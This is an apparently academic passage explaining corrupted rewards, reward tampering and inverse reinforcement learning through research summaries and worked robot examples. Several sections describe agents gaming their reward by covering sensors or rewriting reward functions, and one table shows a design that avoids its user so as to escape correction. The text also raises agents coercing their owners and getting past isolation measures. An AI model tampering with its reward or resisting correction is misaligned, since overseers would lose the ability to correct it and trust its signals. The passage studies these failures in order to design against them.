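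Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

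Suppose a robot can move between two rooms with observed rewards of 1 and 0. In one world the observations are correct, and in another they are reversed. If the robot spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the room that shows 1, its average true reward is $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. It therefore earns at most 1/2 in at least one of them, while a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 1 in both.

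This is unsurprising, because a signal that could mean anything carries no information. The next theorem assumes that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. They construct sets of possible worlds, each world with at most two corrupt states, where both agents can do almost as badly as possible.

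Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. A Bayesian robot that thinks corruption is unlikely explores them all and settles in the room that shows 1. But the observations fit another world equally well, in which that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. If the robot is in that world, it gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step, and it never finds out because it has already explored every room.

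The theorem describes the worst case, but a Bayesian agent does as well as any agent can on average across the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. If its beliefs about corruption are accurate, that worst case is rare. But the agent can't use its rewards to check those beliefs, so whoever supplied them is responsible for their accuracy.

### Hearing about a state from somewhere else

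The ten-room robot is stuck because it learns the reward of each room only by being in it. If the reward it observes in a room is inflated, it has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn in one state about the reward of another. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

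Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot is given the information that at most one is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), since either observation might be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, each state provides a report on the rewards of both. If both reports give (0, 1), the true rewards must be (0, 1), because matching reports could be false only if both states were corrupt.

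More generally, let $q$ be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn every state's true reward if it can get reports of that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones, so the agent can take a majority vote. Under either condition, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed earlier falls to zero over time.

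Some sources of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor back in the laboratory can evaluate situations that arose elsewhere, and a story available almost anywhere can describe almost any situation. Watching a person act is a borderline case because it mostly tells the agent about states close to the present one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state and concludes that the person wants to stay there. No other state provides evidence against this conclusion, so the agent stays there too.

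The guarantee assumes that corruption depends only on the agent's current state and that the agent knows which state that is. It would fail if the agent could surround itself with false evidence, including false reports from supervisors. In practice, an independent check on the sensor can still help the robot more than better reasoning about the sensor's own readings.

If no check is available, the designer can use *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, in which the agent chooses at random among all states with an observed reward above some threshold instead of always taking the highest. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, and the agent can stay in any state in a world with plentiful rewards, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

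Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps, with the quantiliser's threshold at 0.8.

| Good tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Quantiliser: observed | Quantiliser: true |
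|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The observed rewards are nearly the same throughout, so an engineer who looked only at those would see little difference between the agents. The quantiliser's true reward also varied widely between runs, because if it happened to pick the corrupt tile, the rest of that run went badly.

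### Whether the signal might be the goal

The robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that its owner wants a good reading for its own sake. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that no observation can refute a hypothesis of this kind. When people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they like, and it may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself.

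In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The box is never wrong, which removes the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing. But the number still has to reach the agent, so somebody points a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it on as reward. The agent's experience then fits both the hypothesis that its goal is a high number on the box and the hypothesis that its goal is a high number in front of the camera.

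Suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 on it up to the camera while the box shows 0.3, and receives a reward of 1. If the agent treats the reward it receives as the true reward, it must reject the box hypothesis, which predicted 0.3. The camera hypothesis will pass every such test, because the reward always matches what the camera sees.

An agent with an error model would reason differently. The household robot initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the owner wanting a clean room. Suppose it covers the sensor in a dusty room and receives a 1. A robot that takes this reward at face value lowers that probability to 0. A robot that knows a covered sensor gives a 1 expected that reward under both hypotheses, so its beliefs stay at 0.9 and 0.1. It avoids the false conclusion but learns nothing that would lower the 0.1. Cohen and colleagues are therefore right that observation can't eliminate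 the unwanted hypothesis, even for this robot. The weight of that hypothesis depends on the robot's initial beliefs.

A small weight can still matter. Suppose the robot can tidy and then cover the sensor as well, at no extra cost. If the owner wants a clean room, this succeeds with probability 0.8, and if the owner wants a good reading, it always succeeds:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$$

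Tidying alone is worth 0.8, so the robot tidies and then covers the sensor anyway. The consistency constraint would forbid this, because one time in five the room would be dusty when the robot covered the sensor.

Getting from this argument to a prediction about advanced agents takes several further assumptions, and each has a reply.

- *The agent thinks of the unwanted hypothesis.* A simple learner may have no way to represent where its reward comes from. This reply weakens as agents improve, because an agent that models the world as well as a person does would notice the camera.
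- *It has no strong initial bias against that hypothesis.* A designer could try to build one in, and then the agent might never find tampering worthwhile. The difficulty is that the designer would have to describe the intended goal well enough for the agent to favour it, and the point of using reward was to avoid having to do that.
- *Testing the hypotheses is cheap.* Holding up a card costs little, but an agent might expect its owner to switch it off for trying, or might value an accurate signal too much to risk it. If the agent takes rewards at face value, though, one cheap and unnoticed test is enough.
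- *The agent pursues whatever its rewards seem to indicate.* Training with reward may not produce such an agent. Like the people who refuse an addictive drug, an agent may plan with the values it already has. The reply doesn't help with an agent that keeps revising its idea of success to match the rewards it receives.
- *It is able to interfere.* An owner can limit what the agent can reach, for example by sealing the sensor in a box. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

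The bias and the pursuit of reward seem most open to dispute, since both depend on how engineers build and train the agent, and the argument about messages and their meaning doesn't settle either one.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem and have concerns about all of them. Besides quantilisation and inferring goals from behaviour, they consider agents that care only about the near future, imitate people, or avoid risk. Risk aversion helps in the robot's case. If the robot judges each plan by the hypothesis that gives it the lower value, tidying is worth 0.8, covering is worth 0, and tidying followed by covering is worth 0.8. The robot then gains nothing by tampering after the job, but it has no reason to avoid tampering either.

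### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its goal while it acts may also influence what it learns without tampering with a sensor. Suppose the robot can ask either of two owners which room to clean, and one always names the small bedroom while the other always names the large kitchen. The robot then determines its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the owner who names the bedroom because that job is easier.

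*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) calls such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. The naive inferrer's process is riggable because covering the sensor raises the expected probability that the owner wants a good reading from 0.1 to 1. The consistency constraint prevents this by requiring that expected probability to stay at 0.1.

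A robot can still benefit from tampering with an unriggable process. For example, a single owner might always ask it to clean the dirtier room, which is equally likely to be the kitchen or the bedroom. Before reading the request, the robot can change it to name the other room. The process is unriggable because the robot expects to clean each room half the time whether or not it makes the change. But if it always makes the change, it always gets the cleaner room, which is less work. The reversed sensor that the consistency constraint failed to rule out is an example of the same problem.

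The stronger property is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function is a fact about the world that the agent can gather evidence about but can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating and conclude that an agent can't manipulate such a process. If the robot treats the owner's actual wish as the fact to discover, and knows that it swapped the names, it reads "bedroom" as "kitchen" and gains nothing by the swap.

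The guarantee covers what the agent learns but not how it learns it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may still want information enough to interrogate its owner by force.

### Designs that remove the motive

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

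| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Its current reward function, allowing for how a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring how a change would alter its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
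| The intended reward function, inferred from the user | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function it would have had after following a fixed safe policy | Works out that this function pays for diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third agents both judge the future by the reward function they have now, like the robot that left its program alone because rewriting it to "always a million" would leave the dust in place. An agent at time $k$ scores a later state $S_t$ with its present function, $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, instead of the function it will have by then, $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. This removes the motive to rewrite the program, but it also gives the second agent a reason to resist correction, since a corrected successor would stop collecting rocks. The third agent plans as if it would follow its present function forever, so it has no reason to cause a change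 or prevent one. The drawback is that it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

These results depend on assumptions about what else the reward function affects, such as the assumption that nobody else reacts to it. An agent that could win a partner's trust by visibly changing its reward function would have a reason to change it, even if it judged the outcome by the old one.

The last two agents in the table have uninfluenceable learning processes. The one that infers the intended function is closest to the evidential reading, and it needs an error model for the user's data. It can't learn that model from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply the model. A common choice is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but that doesn't specify what the data look like after the agent has tampered with them. If the model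 is wrong, the agent may also treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent that estimates what would have happened under a safe policy avoids this problem, because it can learn from experience how users update reward functions. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

None of this stops a robot from covering its sensor with a cloth, because that changes the reward function's input, not the function itself. One solution is to make rewards depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions completes the task, a reward function can reward only that sequence, but then the designer might as well program the sequence directly.

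A more practical solution, from Bill Hibbard, computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Suppose the household robot has a good model of its room and drops the cloth over its sensor when the dust level is 8. The reading falls to 0, but the robot still believes the level is 8, because it knows it covered the sensor and expects to see the dust again if the cloth comes off. Its reward, 10 minus the dust level it believes is there, is therefore still 2, so it gains nothing by covering the sensor.

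For this to work, the robot's observations must sometimes reveal the real state of the room, and the reward program must read the robot's beliefs correctly. The second requirement is hard to meet if the beliefs are patterns of numbers inside a neural network, because the meaning of those patterns may change with further training. The robot could also learn to form beliefs that the program misreads.

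Everitt and colleagues show that some of these designs can be combined so that, under their assumptions, an agent has no motive to tamper with either the reward function or its input. The designer still has to choose the right thing to reward. A robot rewarded for each reduction in dust would still spill dust in order to clean it up, without tampering with its sensor or program.

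## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

An owner who can't write a good reward function may still be able to show the robot how to clean. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published some of the earliest methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

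If the robot only copied its owner, it could do no better than the owner and might not know what to do in a new house. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives these as reasons for learning a reward function instead, and adds that people may find a reward function easier to interpret.

### What goes in and what comes out

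The observer knows the states, the actions, the discount rate and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also has the demonstrator's policy, or a record of behaviour from which to estimate it. It never sees the demonstrator's reward signal. From this information, it infers a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal.

Suppose that reward depends only on the state, and let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state. Call the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$. The values of the demonstrator's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The demonstrator's action is optimal if the next states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,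 a university lecture, derives Ng and Russell's condition in this way:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

A reward of 0 in every state makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any observed policy. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the all-zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the reward function with the widest margin is the true one.

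### Demonstrators who slip at random

The all-zero reward also stops fitting everything if the observer assumes that demonstrators make occasional mistakes. Brian Ziebart and colleagues took this approach in 2008 with *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ as

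$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(R_w(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(R_w(\xi'))} \qquad R_w(\xi) = \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a step, such as whether it crosses the carpet, and $w$ holds the reward for each feature. If two routes have total rewards of 2 and 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time. The observer adjusts $w$ until the model's average features match the demonstrator's. If the owner crosses the carpet twice per trip and the model predicts five crossings, the observer must lower the weight on carpet.

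The formula assumes that a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward, and that the demonstrator has no preference between paths with equal totals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that when actions have uncertain results, simply multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities implicitly assumes that the demonstrator cares only about immediate reward.

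Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed a Bayesian version, which gives a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single answer. With a common model of noisy choice, it is

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a'))}$$

where $D$ is the record of behaviour and $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator judges the long-run value of every action correctly, then slips at random, less often when the slip would cost more. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses blindly, and at a high $\beta$ it almost never errs.

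Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the owner values tidying 1 more than resting and that the owner values them equally. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who prefers tidying picks it 73% of the time, and an indifferent owner picks it half the time. After the owner tidies five times in a row, the observer's probability that the owner prefers tidying rises from 50% to 87%.

Neither method allows for systematic mistakes. Someone who forgets their keys every morning looks like someone who wants to leave them behind.

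### Whose reward, and how well they know it

On the evidential reading, an agent learns about its own objective from its own reward signal, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning an observer infers a person's reward function from that person's actions. The observer may then adopt the inferred reward function as its own goal, as the robot does in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but the method assumes that the person has a reward function.

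A good fit doesn't confirm this, because a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else makes any fixed behaviour optimal, even a falling leaf's. Wentworth and Lorell's test would exclude this reward function because it is no shorter than a list of the behaviour itself.

The demonstrator may also have a reward function but not know it yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. The service observes which films the user picks, but not the reward the user experiences from each one.

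They start with the weak assumption that the user is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero. The service can then find good films by predicting that the user's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the service's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the user's own loss. But it can't learn how much the user likes anything else. A user who watches only thrillers may find other films worthless or may like every genre equally, and no algorithm can tell which.

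The service can learn more if the user makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. It can then work out rewards from how often the user picks each genre:

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\text{share of thrillers}}{\text{share of comedies}}$$

Suppose a thriller is really worth 2 more than a comedy to the user and $\beta = 1$. For the first 100 evenings the user thinks the two are equally good, and after that the user knows the truth. On average, the service would infer the following:

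| Evenings observed | Share of thrillers | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 1.96 |

After 100 evenings, the service has correctly measured the user's estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Later evenings outweigh the early ones, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero if the user learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option some of the time. This result depends on the user's estimate eventually becoming correct. If the user always judged food by its sugar, like the pastry eater in de Font-Reaulx's example, the observer would only measure the mistake more precisely with more data.

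### Two reward functions with the same policy

Even a demonstrator who knows their reward function perfectly may not reveal it. The main reason is *potential-based shaping*, the method that lets a chess programmer add hints safely. The hints, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each step, can use any function $\Phi$ of the state. Along any trajectory, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

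because every term except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The return of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose a walker is either in a valley or on a summit and at each step can stay or move to the other place. One walker likes the view and gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the summit. Another hates climbing, mildly enjoys the view and loves sledging down. The discount rate is 0.9, and we calculate the long-run value of a move by assuming that the walker makes the best choices afterwards.

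| Move | View-lover: reward | View-lover: long-run value | Sledger: reward | Sledger: long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest in the valley | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Climb | 1 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| Stay on the summit | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Go down | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Shaping the view-lover's rewards with $\Phi(\text{valley}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{summit}) = -10$ gives the sledger's rewards. Both walkers climb the hill and stay there. The sledger never sledges because the penalty for climbing back is too large. In each place, the better move is worth exactly 1 more than the other for both walkers, so even their random slips would be equally frequent. An observer could not tell which walker was on this hill, however long they watched.

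### What a second setting reveals

Cao and colleagues describe every reward function that fits a given policy. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how random they are, so it takes every action some of the time. If $\pi$ is its policy, the reward functions that fit are exactly

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

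where $v$ can be any function of the state and turns out to be the demonstrator's value function. The behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes from immediate reward and how much from the future. On the hill there are four unknown rewards, and the observer can measure only two independent probabilities, one in each place. That leaves two numbers free.

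A different discount rate can separate immediate from future reward. If the rate falls to 0.5, the view-lover still climbs. The sledger now rests in the valley, because the climb costs 8 and the view afterwards is worth only 2. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward function up to a constant if the pair is *value-distinguishing*. This means that

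$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a]$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, where the tildes mark the second setting. The hill passes this test with rates of 0.9 and 0.5. It also passes if the rate stays the same but ice makes some climbs fail.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second setting. Suppose the observer watches many two-step outings from the valley and knows what finishing in each place is worth to the walker. On the last step, the walker has no later moves to consider, so its choices show the difference in immediate reward between the two moves. Its choices on the first step then show how much better it is to be on the summit with one step left. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks of fixed length, if the available actions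 vary the route enough.

These theorems assume that the reward function is the same in both settings and that the model of how the demonstrator chooses is correct. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can also produce large errors in the inferred reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a more practical arrangement, in which an agent works for a person on a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting badly, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The aim is to minimise the number of these surprises.

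### What each kind of data leaves open

Behaviour is only one source of evidence about a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the function after unlimited data of several kinds.

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes all the optimal actions and no others | Everything except which actions are optimal |
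| A policy with Boltzmann or maximum-entropy noise | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | At least the scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible steps |

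Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If a person prefers one trajectory 73% of the time, and the noise is Boltzmann with $\beta = 1$, the difference in return is about 1. If the person never errs, their choice shows only which trajectory is better, which may not be enough to decide what the agent should do when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the person ranks three outcomes, and the agent must choose between the middle one for certain and an even chance of the other two. The ranking is the same whether the values are 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 2 and 5, but the agent should take the certain outcome in the first case and gamble in the second.

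This advantage depends on knowing the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues also note that real demonstrations are rarely perfect or Boltzmann-rational, so learning algorithms are often based on false assumptions about their data.

### A person's values and a person's mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how the demonstrator makes mistakes. They define a *planner* as whatever turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of a person's skills and biases, and plays the same role for behaviour as an error model does for a reward signal. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

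Every reward function passes this test with some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the person may also make mistakes there. A robot that acts on its inferred reward function could then have at least half of the worst possible regret, by the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards.

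When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Suppose the robot's owner stays up late every night and is tired every morning.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Puts off unwelcome tasks | Values sleep | Wants to sleep but is bad at going to bed |
| Ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
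| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, otherwise 0 | Wants exactly this life and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, otherwise 0 | Hates it all and always chooses the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because each needs only the policy and a short instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible pair to be longer. Even if it isn't, reversing both its planner and its reward function gives a pair with the same behaviour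 and the opposite values, from a program of about the same length.

One reply is that the argument would also count against physics. A physicist could describe the world with no laws and a list of everything that happens, yet simplicity still leads physicists to good laws. If people's behaviour comes from values and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour may be the one that contains them. This is a good reason to doubt that the sensible pair must be longer. But it shows at best that the sensible pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, because a short addition to that program would still produce one of them. A tie also matters more here than in physics, because two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful to an engineer, while a robot that has its owner's values backwards would do the wrong thing.

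Small differences in length might still break the tie. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, 20 extra bits make a pair about a million times less likely. But these lengths depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Reversing the values may add no bits in a language where "highest" and "lowest" are equally short.

Another reply is that we could study the person's brain, since the theorem concerns only behaviour. That would add evidence, but the case of Homer and the chocolate bar suggests that people could agree about the brain's circuits and still disagree about which part counts as desire.

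Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that somebody has to give the observer *normative assumptions*, which it can't get from observation alone. For example, the observer might be told to treat a person's regret the next morning as evidence of a mistake the night before. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions. Their argument therefore allows for learning values from behaviour, but not from behaviour and simplicity alone.

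### Sets of rewards and imperfect demonstrators

Many researchers now compute the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour and put off choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) traces this approach to work from 2021 and extends it to recorded data, where the learner can't try actions itself.

A robot that has to act still needs a way to choose between reward functions that explain the same behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note that someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and that researchers have no agreed rule for choosing between such explanations. For rewards that vary over time, they choose the reward function that changes least often, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds it exactly. This works well if the person's rewards are stable, which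 the observer has to know from another source.

Working with sets of reward functions also makes it possible to learn from several people when none of them is an expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best, and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

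Suppose an observer is trying to infer the rewards of three roads to work, which add up to 1. One driver always takes the coast road, whose reward is at most 0.1 below that of the best road. Rewards of 0.6 for the coast road and 0.2 for each of the others fit this driver. A second driver always takes the hill road, whose reward is at most 0.2 below the best. With a reward of 0.2, the hill road would be 0.4 below the best, so the observer can rule out that set of rewards.

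Each new driver can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and the true one stays in it if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small, the set approaches the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. They also show that no demonstrator has to be close to optimal if each badly wrong reward function breaks at least one demonstrator's limit. Maximum-entropy methods can do worse with the same data, because they tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

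The limits are an assumption about people's mistakes that somebody has to supply. If a limit is too strict, it may exclude the true reward function. A reward of 1/3 for every road also satisfies any set of limits, much as the all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. Kim and colleagues therefore need a further rule to avoid choosing it.

### When the ambiguity changes what a robot does

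The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that this is true of most kinds of data when the agent only needs an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. A robot on the original hill, for example, can plan the same route whether it treats the walker as a view-lover or a sledger. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the gamble showed.

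*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application close to this case. Researchers inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Because the recommendations were for the same kind of journey as the data, matching drivers' choices well mattered more than identifying the true reasons for them.

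Economists who infer preferences from behaviour often want to predict the effects of a change that has no precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data show little about what a much lower tax would do. Predicting its effects depends on inferring people's actual preferences, because different preferences could lead to the same purchases under the old tax but different ones under the new tax.

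Skalse and colleagues prove how bad this can get when an action's results change. Suppose that climbing the hill succeeds half the time, and that the walker's true reward is 1 for reaching the summit and 0 for slipping back. A reward function that gives −19 for reaching the summit and 20 for slipping also averages 0.5, so it fits the same behaviour. If the path improves and every climb succeeds, a robot with the wrong function would stay in the valley. Any pair of numbers with that average would fit, so the data put no limit on the reward the robot might expect from a successful climb.

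This problem disappears if reward may depend only on the state and action, not on the result, but shaping then causes a different problem. Suppose ice makes three climbs in four fail. The sledger now loses 8 on every attempt for a one-in-four chance of reaching a summit worth 20, so an attempt is worth −8 + 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, and the sledger stays at home. The view-lover gets 1 for each attempt and keeps climbing. If the rewards instead depended on where each attempt ended, both would keep climbing, because shaping preserves the best policy under any transition probabilities if the discount rate stays the same.

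Places the demonstrator never visits are a simpler source of error. Shah and colleagues tested a program that infers forbidden areas from 20 journeys across a small grid, half by a traveller who liked grass and half by one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden because neither traveller entered it, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no journey happened to cross. A household robot could make the same mistake about a spare room that its owner had no reason to enter.

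## The written reward function as a clue to what its designer wanted

Writing a reward function is also behaviour, so an observer can try to infer what aim would explain it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with those kinds of terrain in mind and tests it on maps that contain nothing else, but the robot later encounters lava.

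If the robot takes the function as the definition of its task, it may drive straight through lava, because the function has no penalty for it. But Alice never decided that lava was harmless. The test maps had no lava, so a huge penalty for it would have led to the same behaviour as no penalty. Her function is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass but none about lava. Her reward differs from her aim because of her own limits as a designer, whereas Singh and colleagues' simulated bird needed a reward that differed from fitness because of the bird's limits.

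### From the written function to the intended one

*Inverse reward design* is the problem of inferring the true reward function from the written one and the environment that the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to behaviour they would truly like in that environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

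Here $\tilde w$ holds the weights in the written function, $w^*$ holds the true weights, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment without any rewards. A trajectory $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot with the written function follows that trajectory in training. The expectation is the average true reward that this robot earns in training. $\beta$ measures the designer's skill, just as it measures the skill of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

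This is an error model for designers, and Bayes' rule turns it into a belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)} \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_{w'} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{w'})$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features of the robot's training behaviour under the written function, and $\phi_{w'}$ is the same average under an alternative $w'$ that the designer could have written. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ compares the written function with those alternatives. Without this division, a candidate that gave high reward to all behaviour would seem to explain any written function well.

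The divisor also takes a lot of computation, because each alternative requires solving a new planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of alternatives. Another replaces the sum over functions with a sum over trajectories, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the second approximation, the robot computes what it would do in training under the written function, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward function from those demonstrations.

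### A vase that the training rooms lacked

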